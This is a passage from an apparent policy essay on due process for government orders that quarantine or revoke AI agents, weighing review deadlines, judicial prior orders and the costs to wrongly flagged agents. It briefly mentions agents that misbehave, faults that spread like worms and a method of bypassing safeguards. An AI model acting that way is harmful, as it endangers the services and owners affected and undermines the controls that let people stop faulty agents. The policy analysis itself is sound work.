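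A population-level revocation, such as an order against every agent built on one model, resembles the drilling moratorium if the only evidence is that some of the agents misbehaved, but it is more like the grounding of the 737 MAX if the agency can identify a fault that they probably share. Narrowing the condition as evidence comes in, as in the earlier example of the double payments, would therefore make an order easier to defend and less harmful.

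Review also has to be quick enough to help those an order wrongly excludes. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force throughout, and an unanswered request would count as refused. The company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

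Suppose an order covered the 9,990 sound agents that the detector wrongly flagged in the earlier example. If the company used its full 48 hours and the secretary took all five days, those agents would lose about 1.7 million hours of work, worth $3.4 million at $2 an hour. If the order expired after 24 hours unless a judge extended it, the loss would be about $480,000. In either case, the agents' owners could not appeal under the bill, because only the company can.

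### Requiring a judge's order first

If officials must first get an order from someone independent, such as a judge, that person can examine the evidence before anyone loses access. In June, Anthropic had to comply with an order whose grounds the government never published. A judge might have asked whether other models could do the same thing, and why nationality was relevant to a method of bypassing safeguards. Officials who expect such questions also have a reason to prepare better evidence.

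A judge can issue a prior order before the owner is identified, as the botnet cases show. The order also protects the companies that carry it out, which might otherwise hesitate for fear of a lawsuit. If most services have already refused the agents on their own authority, the judge has to decide only about the few that have not, so waiting for the order does less damage.

The main objection to requiring a judge's approval is that a judge acting in a hurry may provide little real scrutiny. The judge would normally hear only from the agency, since warning a hostile owner would defeat the purpose, and would probably depend on the agency's account of a technical fault. The review would still delay the quarantine. If the fault spreads fast, even the few services still outside the quarantine could keep the outbreak going, as happened in the worm simulations when filtering was partial.

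Whether an agency needs a judge's approval should depend on what the order does and how long it lasts. An agency should be able to order a quarantine of up to 24 hours without a judge if it publishes the criterion used to select the agents and the evidence that they share a fault. It should need a judge to extend the quarantine, permanently revoke credentials or obtain an owner's name. When the harm is steady and does not spread, as when a fixed group of agents posts spam, there is time to get a judge's order before any quarantine.

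The agents' owners should also be able to ask for review. A company that has lost one model for a day may prefer not to challenge its regulator, but a small business whose only booking agent has stopped working has a strong reason to.
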